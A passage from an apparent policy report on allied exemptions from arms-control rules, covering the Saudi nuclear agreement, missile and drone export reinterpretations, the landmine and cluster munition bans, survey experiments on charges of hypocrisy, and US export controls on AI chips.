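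An opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2026) argues that Washington had enough leverage to get more from Saudi Arabia, which depends on American defence systems and military help against Iran and would put them at risk by going elsewhere for nuclear technology. South Korea was similarly dependent in 1975, but Washington has treated Saudi Arabia much more leniently. The comparison is imperfect, because American officials had found that South Korea was working on a bomb, while Saudi Arabia has asked openly for civilian technology. But it suggests that Washington now sees more drawbacks to pressing its partners, or expects less from doing so.

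### Nephew's change of mind

Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, published two assessments of the agreement seven weeks apart. He wrote *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, published on 29 July, with only press reports available. In it, he concluded that Congress should probably seek amendments, because Saudi Arabia might develop advanced nuclear capabilities without the necessary inspections.

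After reading the text, he thought it much better than the reports had suggested. The joint study would consider proliferation and American interests as well as commercial value. Including conversion would limit Saudi Arabia's ability to make large amounts of feed material for a secret plant. The bar on restricted data and the cap on enrichment also reassured him, and he argued that the requirement to work with American suppliers gave Washington an effective veto over Saudi nuclear projects. He suspected that the administration might have let worse terms leak to make the real ones look good.

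His case for the American veto depends on Saudi Arabia keeping its whole programme within the agreement. Menton asks what would happen to facilities outside it, which the public text does not fully specify. The reported ten-year provision would matter especially here, because it would allow Riyadh to leave the arrangement for enrichment just when it had gained experience with reactors.

Nephew is still concerned about Saudi cheating and about the precedent. He also insists that the assessment should not depend on who the partner is, since the same terms would be risky for any state that lacks these capabilities. Rockwood applies a similar test to the Australian submarine arrangement. Menton points out that the Saudi terms may be hard to copy, which makes the precedent somewhat less worrying. Inspections tied to American cooperation would be inadequate for a country that buys most of its nuclear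 technology from others, so Washington would have a technical reason to refuse the same terms elsewhere. The administration could give that reason more easily if it published the conditions under which a bilateral agreement can replace the protocol.

### Congress and the condition on Israel

Trump has added one condition, which is unrelated to nuclear safety. On 23 July he posted that the agreement was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text sent to Congress contains no such requirement, and the Saudi government says it will recognise Israel only if there is a path to a Palestinian state. If Trump holds to the condition, he may delay his own agreement. He would also show other governments that want the Saudi terms that they cannot get them by improving their nuclear records.

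Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October. Markey later called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Congressional aides expected a close Senate vote on 3 December or in the following week. To block the agreement, the resolution needs a simple majority in both houses and, if Trump vetoes it, two-thirds of each. Aides from both parties doubted it could survive a veto.

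The review period began on 14 September and ends on 13 December, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Unless Congress blocks the agreement, it can take effect after 14 December through an exchange of diplomatic letters. Merkley and Markey have promised to seek stricter terms when Democrats take control of Congress in January. One option is a law that makes exports to Saudi Arabia conditional on the Additional Protocol. Congress similarly attached nonproliferation conditions to export licences under the American agreement with China.

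## Missiles, landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have also had to decide how the rules for other weapons apply to allies. The negotiators of the 1997 landmine treaty refused the United States an exception. A clause in the 2008 convention on cluster munitions lets members fight alongside allies who still use the weapon. Each government interprets the rules on missile exports for itself, and Washington has repeatedly reinterpreted them to make sales to its partners easier.

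### Missile limits for South Korea

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, known as Category I. Members should treat export requests for these with a "strong presumption" of refusal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Each government issues its own licences, and no other member can veto a sale.

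The regime restricts exports and leaves members free to decide what they build for themselves. South Korea accepted a separate limit on its own missiles in 1979 in exchange for American technology. According to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021), its missiles could fly no further than 180 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. The United States was holding an ally to a stricter rule than it asked of most other states, and then relaxed it in steps:

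- In January 2001, after five years of consultations, South Korea raised its range limit to 300 kilometres. On the same day, the United States backed its immediate entry into the MTCR, as Wagner (2001), in *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*, reported.
- In 2012 the limit rose to 800 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) links this to 2010, when North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island.
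- In 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, the two governments removed the payload limit.
- In May 2021 they ended the restrictions altogether.

The first step brought South Korea up to the MTCR's own threshold, so Washington could present it as moving an ally onto a common standard, which it could not do for the later steps. Those steps still broke no MTCR rule, so they were closer to a loosening of bilateral terms than to a waiver. It is hard to name a country that gave up its own restraint because of them, and North Korea had already been building longer-range missiles for decades. The concessions may even have helped the nuclear rules, if a South Korean government with powerful conventional missiles feels less need for a bomb, though South Koreans still openly debate acquiring one.

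### When a drone counts as a missile

Large armed drones such as the American Reaper meet the definition of Category I, although unlike missiles they return after a mission. In March 2018 the United States proposed that the MTCR's members relax the rules for slower drones. The members did not agree, and in July 2020 the Trump administration went ahead alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, Washington would treat selected Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which carries no presumption of refusal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* adds that American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for the change for years.

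President Biden kept the policy. In January 2025, just before leaving office, he allowed more flexibility for certain recipients, according to CSIS's *MTCR Reform*. The 2020 speed limit lasted until that September, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports in the same way as exports of fighter jets such as the F-16 (Gordon, 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). On 13 August 2026 the Commerce Department eased controls on commercial drones. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) notes that the White House imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones the same day, which suggests that the administration was at least as interested in industry as in arming partners.

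Apart from Biden's change, these decisions do not formally favour particular buyers. They reclassify the weapon, and officials then decide case by case who can buy it. The Washington Institute noted in 2025 that it was uncertain whether clear principles would follow for which drones the United States would export and to whom.

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* defends the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as "part of the solution, not as the problem", and calls for more radical reform. Its case is strongest where buyers can easily turn to other suppliers, as they usually can for drones. An American official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China".

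It is hard to say that other suppliers followed the American example of 2020. China, which is not a member of the MTCR, was selling armed drones in the Middle East well before then. Turkey, which is a member, agreed in 2023 to sell Saudi Arabia the Akinci, a drone that exceeds both Category I limits. Turkey could have cited the American policy, but it had been building up its drone exports for years. No other member seems to have announced a matching reinterpretation. A better test would be whether a member began exporting long-range ballistic missiles on similar reasoning, because members have kept much more closely to the old presumption against those exports.

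### A landmine ban without the United States

In September 1997, at the final negotiations in Oslo on a ban on antipersonnel landmines, the United States asked for changes, including an exception for the mines that helped defend South Korea. The other governments refused, and the treaty they adopted allows no reservations. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

The ban spread widely anyway, and by 2025 the treaty had 166 members, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but only 15 outside the treaty still make them or keep the option of making them. Legal trade had almost stopped before the treaty existed, partly because the United States suspended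 its exports in 1992.

The United States also came close to following the treaty without joining it. In 2014 President Obama ordered American forces to give up antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea, much the same exception the United States had failed to get in Oslo. Because it was outside the treaty, it remained free to change its policy. Trump dropped the policy in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and Trump reversed American limits again in 2025. In November 2024, under Biden, the United States decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which could not lawfully accept them because it was a member of the treaty. Mine survivors joined a protest against the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia later that month, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

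Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) cites evidence from the latest Landmine Monitor that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines on Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but the system involved, GATOR, normally scatters antipersonnel mines as well.

An exception for Korea might have prevented some of this, if the United States had joined the landmine treaty and complied with it everywhere else. But the Senate would have had to approve the treaty, and two years later it rejected the nuclear test ban. The negotiators could have weakened the text and still not gained the United States as a member.

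### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Lebanon has joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, equal to more than a quarter of the total that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028. Polish officials have also raised the idea of exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Such exports would revive a trade that had almost disappeared.

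The treaty's withdrawal rule may have encouraged these governments to leave while they were still at peace. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is at war on that day, it remains a member until the war ends. A government that expects an invasion and may want to use mines must therefore give notice at least six months before the war begins. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave under this rule, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Human Rights Watch says the treaty does not permit suspension, and that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines in violation of it.

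UN officials and many delegations criticised the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and more than 47 countries expressed concern or regret about that decision, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). These reactions suggest that many governments still cared about both bans, but the criticism did not keep any of the five countries in the landmine treaty.

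The American position is a weak explanation for the exits. The United States had been outside the treaty for all of its 28 years, and these governments joined anyway. Finland and Poland joined reluctantly, and only in 2012. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with its heavy use of mines, changed their view of how useful mines were. This fits the theory that states comply while their rivals pose little threat, although Russia had never accepted the ban.

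### How Article 21 works

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill for years. When governments negotiated a ban in 2008, several asked to exempt their own models. In a statement to the convention's members, Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls challenging these governments to prove that a specific weapon was accurate and reliable enough. It cites findings that about 10 percent of submunitions failed to explode on impact and that a quarter of those designed to self-destruct did not work as intended.

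The negotiators settled on published technical criteria. The ban on cluster munitions does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy and deactivate itself. Any country may build such a weapon, so the exemption is based on criteria, although these happened to suit shells that German, French and Swedish companies were already making.

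Alliances raised a different problem. The convention forbids members to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. A British officer planning an operation with American forces could break that rule if the Americans then used the weapon. Article 21 addresses this in three parts:

1. Members must encourage other countries to join, tell their allies about their obligations, and do their best to discourage use.
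2. Members and their soldiers may still take part in military cooperation and operations with countries that might use cluster munitions.
3. Members may not themselves use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapon. They also may not expressly ask for its use when the choice of munition is entirely theirs.

Like the safeguards clause on submarine fuel, Article 21 is open to every member but mainly helps those with a particular kind of ally.

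It is unclear whether Article 21 was necessary. When the coalition compiled its 2025 report, 23 of NATO's 32 members belonged to the convention. But until the recent withdrawals, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the landmine treaty, which has no such clause. Britain, Canada and Australia, among others, had simply declared that joint operations with non-members did not count as forbidden assistance. An advantage of Article 21 over those declarations is that the convention's members agreed on it together and attached duties to it.

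### Storage, transit and Ukraine

Article 21 does not specify whether a member may let an ally keep cluster munitions on its soil. A strict reading of the ban on assistance would forbid it, but a lenient reading would allow it because the text stops a member from stockpiling the weapon "itself". The United States removed its stocks from Norway and Britain by 2010, but kept some in Germany.

The German stocks became important when the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions. The United States announced at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, and some of those weapons crossed Germany. According to Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban*, this could amount to forbidden assistance. Germany's best defence is the convention's definition of a transfer, which requires a change of ownership and control as well as movement across a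 border. If the munitions belonged to the United States until they reached Ukraine, Germany transferred nothing, though it could still be accused of assistance.

A newer case is harder to defend. According to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey through private companies, including some from Bulgaria, which is a member of the convention. A commercial deal by a Bulgarian company would be difficult to describe as military cooperation between allies, especially if the company owned the munitions at some point during the transfer.

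Members have nevertheless kept to the central prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the text in May 2008. Members have also destroyed all the stocks they declared for destruction, nearly 1.5 million munitions.

But growth has almost stopped. The coalition counts 40 ratifications before the convention took effect in 2010, 46 more by September 2015, ten in roughly the next five years, and one since. The American transfers to Ukraine cannot have caused most of the slowdown, because most of it came before them.

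American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine may have contributed to Lithuania's exit from the convention banning them. Baltic Sentinel's *Cluster munition ban lifted* cites a Lithuanian report that the idea of leaving first came up in 2023, when the transfers began. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, but its government said it needed every available means of defence, and several of its NATO neighbours had never joined the convention. Of the cases here, this comes closest to one ally's exemption prompting another to leave a rule. But both decisions responded to the same war, and Lithuania might have decided to leave because of the fighting even without the American transfers.

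A paper for the September 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists the withdrawal among the convention's growing challenges but describes it as an exercise of national sovereignty. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it, and 138 countries voted in favour, including 25 that are not members of the convention.

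### Refusal, a written clause and later reinterpretation

| | Missile regime | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of allies | Each government interprets the rules | American request refused | Joint operations allowed by Article 21 |
| United States | Member | Outside | Outside |
| Members | 35 | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | None | Five | One |
| Main strain | Looser American rules on drones | Exits, and new use by Ukraine | Transit and transfers to Ukraine |

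The number of withdrawals does not show that Article 21 retains members better than an outright refusal. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland could leave only the landmine treaty, because they had never joined the cluster munitions convention. Lithuania belonged to both treaties, and neither design stopped it from leaving when it felt threatened by Russia.

The designs differ more clearly in how far an exception can grow. The United States exempted slower drones in 2020 and dropped the speed limit in 2025 without needing anyone's consent, and any other member of the missile regime could do the same. Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention is vague about storage and transit, but critics can cite its list of forbidden acts, and no government can rewrite it alone. The landmine treaty gives its members even less room, so Ukraine had to violate the text openly, and other members could identify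 the breach. A government that wants to help an ally without damaging a rule therefore has a reason to negotiate the exception in advance, though it may get less than it wants.

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions could spread without the United States because most armies could replace these weapons, and a distant power that kept its stocks threatened few of the states that gave theirs up. In this respect the two bans are a poor guide to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed state that stays outside the rules threatens its rivals far more, and those rivals have no comparable substitute. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that military value matters even for mines, because the first governments to leave had come to think they might need mines.

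## Surveys and experiments on charges of hypocrisy

Nobody can tell how much American transfers of cluster munitions contributed to Lithuania's exit from the ban, because the war in Ukraine was also pushing it to leave. In survey experiments, researchers avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups of people the same story with one detail changed, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from that detail. But the respondents are ordinary citizens, who do not decide whether their country complies with a treaty.

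### Whataboutism and American opinion

Governments often respond to an accusation by charging the accuser with something similar, a tactic that journalists call whataboutism. In May 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane to land and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union protested, Russia's foreign ministry replied that they had reacted very differently in 2013, when the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna because American officials wrongly thought Edward Snowden was on it. Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, tested whether such replies work on Americans.

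Their main survey, in August and September 2021, had 2,452 respondents. Each read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives a French presidential candidate 60 million dollars. In the other, it keeps refugees in overcrowded and violent detention centres and plans to deport them, including children travelling alone. The United States condemns the government and promises to punish it. Chow and Levin varied at random whether the government was Russia's, Turkey's or Germany's, and how it replied. It declined to comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards by citing one of three things:

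- the torture of terrorism suspects, which had nothing to do with either story;
- a similar but old misdeed, such as interfering in at least 23 foreign elections between 1946 and 1959;
- a similar and recent misdeed, such as interfering in at least 23 foreign elections since 2000.

| Foreign government's reply | Approved of how the US behaved | Supported sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 56% | 59% |
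| Denial | 54% | 55% |
| Cited American torture | 49% | 58% |
| Cited a similar, old misdeed | 43% | 50% |
| Cited a similar, recent misdeed | 38% | 49% |

The recent charge lowered approval by 18 points and support for sanctions by 10, compared with no comment. The unrelated charge about torture had no statistically significant effect on support for sanctions. For a safety norm, the drop in support for sanctions is more worrying than the drop in approval, because a president who expects less backing at home may be slower to punish a violation, and governments considering a violation may expect the slower response.

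The age of a misdeed affects how relevant people think it is. Chow and Levin's *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* describes a preliminary survey of 722 Americans about past American interference in elections. About 53 percent thought that examples from the last decade were still relevant, but only 35 percent said the same of examples from the 2000s and 18 percent of those from the 1990s. If people think about exemptions in the same way, India's 2008 waiver is becoming less useful to a government that wants to embarrass Washington. Silence about Israel's weapons began in 1969 but continues today, so it may not lose relevance in the same way.

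Chow and Levin found little sign that Americans take a charge more seriously from a country they like, though they had expected this. The recent charge cut approval from 60 to 39 percent when Russia made it and from 58 to 36 percent when Germany did. The drop was smaller for Turkey, from 50 to 40 percent, perhaps because respondents already knew about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The accuser may have mattered so little because respondents read in each story that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the charge. In real disputes people often hear the charge only from the accusing government, and they may well trust Germany more than Russia.

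To find out why the charges lowered approval, Chow and Levin asked three further questions. About 32 percent of the drop in approval was associated with a weaker belief that the United States was genuinely committed to protecting democracy or human rights. Another 12 percent was associated with doubts that it was the best country to police others, and 5 percent with a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These shares are rough because they assume nothing else affected both these beliefs and approval. They suggest the charge mainly harms the credibility of the state promoting the rule. None of the three questions was about whether interfering in elections or abusing refugees had become more acceptable, so the results do not show whether the charges also weakened the rule itself.

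### When Washington answers back

In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 Americans and let the US government respond to the recent charge. In the election story its answers made almost no difference. Approval was 58 percent without any charge of double standards. With the charge, it was 38 percent whether the government said nothing or dismissed the charge as irrelevant, and 41 percent whether it said it had interfered to promote democracy or said it had reviewed its policies and was now committed to democratic values.

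The government's answers worked better in the refugee story. Approval was 40 percent when the government gave no answer, 47 percent when it pointed to its humanitarian aid and the 3.3 million refugees it had accepted since 1975, and 50 percent when it said it had investigated the complaints and improved conditions. Approval was 57 percent when there had been no charge of hypocrisy.

Drezner hoped that admitting past errors would limit the damage from hypocrisy, while Spektor wanted the accused government to say what it would do about those errors. The results fit Spektor's advice slightly better, because the successful admission described measures already taken and the unsuccessful one offered only a review and a commitment, though the two stories also differ in other ways. Chow and Levin suggest that Americans are more open to such answers on human rights than on national security, which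 would make them less useful to a government defending a nuclear exemption.

The experiment also differs from an allied exemption in who committed the misdeed. Respondents read about the United States' own misdeeds, whereas a government caught secretly enriching uranium would probably point to what Washington tolerates in Israel or has offered Saudi Arabia. Americans might think excusing an ally is less serious than committing the same act, in which case the charge would have less effect, or they might see no difference.

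### Whether Americans judge allies more leniently

Exemptions are easier for a leading state to keep up if its own voters also hold allies to a lower standard. Xu, Chewning and Wang (2025), in *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are*, tested this in two American surveys, one of 1,000 people in late 2022 and one of 4,002 in September 2023. Respondents read about a democracy that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and then said whether the United States should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers independently varied whether the country had a military alliance with the United States and whether it imprisoned or tortured citizens for their beliefs. This 2 × 2 design produces four versions of the story. In the larger survey, support for an attack was:

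| | Abuses human rights | Respects human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not an ally | 46.9% | 38.3% |
| Ally | 46.4% | 33.8% |

A country's human rights abuses raised support for attacking it by about 10.6 points on average. Support for attacking an abusive ally differed by only half a point from support for attacking an abusive country without an alliance. The smaller survey had similar results, and Xu and colleagues conclude that Americans do not apply a double standard to abusive allies. With about a thousand people in each group, however, they could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points.

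Comparing allies with non-allies in the same data is more relevant to nuclear exemptions. Every country in the story was building a bomb, so the comparison shows whether Americans are more tolerant when the country is an ally. They were slightly more tolerant, with support for an attack about 2.5 points lower for allies, averaged over the abusive and rights-respecting versions. If alliances made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The evidence that allies got more lenient treatment was much stronger when Xu and colleagues used the full five-point scale of answers.

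A third of respondents were willing to bomb a democratic ally with a good human rights record. They had just read that the country's motives were unclear and that nuclear weapons would let it blackmail or destroy others, which probably made them more willing to attack. Xu and colleagues add that an ally that builds nuclear weapons without American consent may look unreliable, so the alliance may have reduced support for an attack less than usual. They compare their scenario to the American dispute with Israel in the 1960s, when Washington was lenient. If the survey is a fair guide, most of that leniency came from officials rather than public opinion.

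Americans may be more willing to spare friendly countries from milder punishments. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Omer Zarpli and a 2018 article by Tobias Heinrich and others, both of which found less public support for punishing human rights abuses by strategic partners. Chow and Levin's figures show a similar pattern that they do not emphasise. When the accused government made no comment, 67 percent of respondents wanted sanctions on Russia, 57 percent on Turkey and 52 percent on Germany, though the conduct was identical. Turkey and Germany are both American allies, but dislike of Russia may explain more of the gap than fondness for allies. According to Xu and colleagues, however, Michelle Allendoerfer reported in 2017 that support for punishing abusive recipients of American aid did not depend on their strategic importance.

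### How governments explain a breach at home

A leader who grants an exemption also has to explain it to voters. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, studied how such explanations work when a government has broken a treaty itself. In May 2020 they asked 2,529 Americans to imagine that the United States had violated an agreement in 2025. It had handed somebody over to a country that then tortured them, imposed forbidden tariffs, or failed to destroy a stockpile of chemical weapons. In some versions the government said nothing. In others it used one of three defences:

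- *Atonement*: it apologised, or promised to follow the rules more closely.
- *Disassociation*: it blamed a low-level official and fired them.
- *Attack*: it said that American interests came first, or that the treaty's expert body had no authority to judge the United States.

All three defences won the government more support than silence did. Atonement reduced the share of respondents who expected further violations from over 60 percent to 45 percent, whereas attacking the rule made people more inclined to expect violations. Attacking the rule also raised respondents' belief that the government looks after its citizens, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similar for torture, trade and chemical weapons. No defence did as well as a finding that the government had complied after all, though Morse and Pratt note that respondents may have been rewarding the government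 for being cleared of a false charge.

Chow and Levin found official responses to charges of hypocrisy much less effective, probably because their respondents were judging whether the United States should criticise another country. An apology may persuade people that a government will behave better, but not that it is entitled to punish others.

If voters react to exemptions as they do to breaches, a leader who says an exemption serves the national interest will win their approval but also lead them to expect more exemptions. Foreign governments may come to expect the same, and their expectations about future enforcement matter much more for a safety norm than voters' do. Voters' values also affect which defence a leader picks. Morse and Pratt found that people with hawkish views on foreign policy gave the government less credit for being lawful, and that doves responded better to atonement.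 A president who relies on hawkish voters therefore has less reason to defend an exemption as consistent with the rule.

### People who only say they support a norm

Another problem with surveys about weapons is that some people give the answer they think is respectable. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz 2022) used list experiments to estimate how many do this. In a list experiment, one group sees a list of, for example, four policies, and another group sees the same four plus the use of chemical weapons. Respondents report only how many policies they support, so nobody has to say which ones. If, hypothetically, the groups averaged 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent of people would support using chemical weapons. If only 15 percent said so when asked directly, the other 15 percent would be hiding their view.

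In three such experiments, Blair and colleagues found that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstate their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. They use the term insincere norm-holders for people who oppose these weapons only in public, and warn that scholars who count them as true believers will overstate how strong a norm is. They compare this concealment to the economist Timur Kuran's argument that revolutions surprise everybody because people had been hiding their opposition to the regime.

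An exemption might matter more to these people than to anyone else. They keep quiet because they fear disapproval, and if a leading government excuses a partner's forbidden weapon, they may conclude that the disapproval is weaker than they thought. This is a guess, because the list experiments measured how many people hide their views, not what would make them stop. The group is also fairly small, but some officials may hide their views too, and a few officials can do much more damage than a tenth of the public.

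### Publics outside the United States

Most of the states that might lose faith in a safety norm are not Western, so American respondents are a poor guide to their views. A 2024 survey for the Munich Security Conference covered Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, which together have about a third of the world's population. Eisentraut, in *Standard Deviation*, reports that majorities in all nine countries thought violations of international rules were increasing. Brazil and India were the only countries where more people saw China than the United States as a frequent violator. In Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the United States scored worse than Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two years earlier.

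People who thought badly of American conduct still supported international rules. In every country surveyed, majorities thought that these rules reflect the values and needs of most countries, not only those of the West, and that a good leader criticises allies who depart from them. These answers support the distinction between the credibility of a rule and that of its promoter. However, agreeing with a general principle is easy, and Eisentraut also found very little support for investing in international institutions. The survey asked about international rules in general, and questions about nuclear weapons or inspections might have produced different answers.

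American standing has fallen sharply since then. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*. In Canada, 35 percent called the United States a reliable partner, down from 83 percent in 2022. In Germany, 23 percent thought the United States considered other countries' interests, down from 60 percent in 2023.

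Exemptions for allies are unlikely to explain much of this fall. Across the countries surveyed, median disapproval was 77 percent for President Trump's tariffs and 74 percent for his handling of Iran. Wike and colleagues finished their interviews two months before the Saudi nuclear agreement was signed. The decline may still change how people react to later exemptions. A Canadian who already considers the United States unreliable will learn little from seeing it break another principle, but may also be less willing to accept its reasons for doing so.

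### From opinion to compliance

An exemption can weaken a safety norm through public opinion only if people abroad notice it and conclude that their own country should do less, not merely that the United States is unfair. Their government then has to care what they think and act on it. Morse and Pratt describe a similar sequence for a government's own violations and point out that it can fail at any step. Few citizens anywhere follow the details of safeguards agreements, so most exemptions probably go unnoticed unless politicians take them up.

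Democratic leaders pay some attention to public opinion. Xu and colleagues cite several experiments on political elites, including one with members of the British Parliament, which show that leaders are more likely to pursue a foreign policy when the public supports it. But governments often ignore the public when they have something to gain. No more than a third of people in any of the nine countries in the Munich survey thought that Russia generally followed international rules. India nevertheless bought large amounts of Russian oil, and Brazil's purchases of Russian oil products reportedly surged. In Saudi Arabia and Egypt, whose nuclear choices matter a great deal to the NPT, voters cannot remove the leaders who make those choices.

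In *6+1 Questions* (2024), an interview on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Chow and Levin explain that they surveyed citizens because they could not afford to survey political elites. Officials already know about most double standards, so a reminder might affect them less than it affects the public. Officials also have more reason to ask what an exemption implies for their own country. Chow and Levin expect whataboutism to work on other publics, and call for studies of non-Western countries and of third countries that observe such exchanges. Morse and Pratt cite a 2019 article by Matthew Dale Kim that used experiments in South Korea as well as the United States to study reputation and compliance with human rights law.

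To test allied exemptions directly, researchers would tell people in a country such as Brazil or South Korea about a nuclear rule, then vary what they read about Washington's response to a partner that did not meet it. One group would read that Washington had insisted on the rule, another that it had exempted the partner by name, and a third that it had exempted any state meeting published conditions. Researchers would then ask whether respondents' own government should accept stricter inspections and whether it should seek an exemption for itself. The answers would help separate envy of the partner from a loss of faith in the rule. Asking diplomats and legislators the same questions would bring the answers closer to what states do.

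## Exemptions for partners in existing AI rules

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States controls their export through licences. Whether a sale needs one depends largely on where the buyer is located and where its parent company is headquartered. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, sorts countries into groups. Close partners are in group A:5, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, are in group D:5.

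The United States sets these controls alone, mainly to keep computing power away from rivals, and no treaty commits other governments to them. They are therefore not a safety norm in the way the NPT is, and exempting a partner breaks no shared promise. But they are the best record so far of how the leading state in AI treats its partners, and some of the exemptions depend on security conditions.

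### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then made exceptions by destination. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups:

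- Eighteen allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions.
- About 120 countries faced caps. India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states were in this group.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy the chips.

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer, did not count towards the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security arrangement with the United States.

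A company could also get more chips by meeting American standards for physical and computer security and becoming a "validated end user". Its nationality still affected where it could put its computing power. A validated company from the top group had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-group countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

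The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. BIS wanted to require a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This would have been the first export control on weights in American law, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

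The middle group's terms were partly a criteria-based exemption, because a company there could get more chips by improving its security. For the top group, BIS named the 18 countries and published no criteria by which another country could qualify. The timing also suggests that security was not the only priority. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 2025, but Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that the baseline security duties for validated users began only in January 2026.

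### Objections and withdrawal

The top group included ten of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission immediately expressed concern about the restrictions on the other 17, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which hosts American troops, was among the governments that complained. Nvidia called the rule misguided.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation.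 Steptoe reports that the administration also said they would have undermined diplomatic relations.

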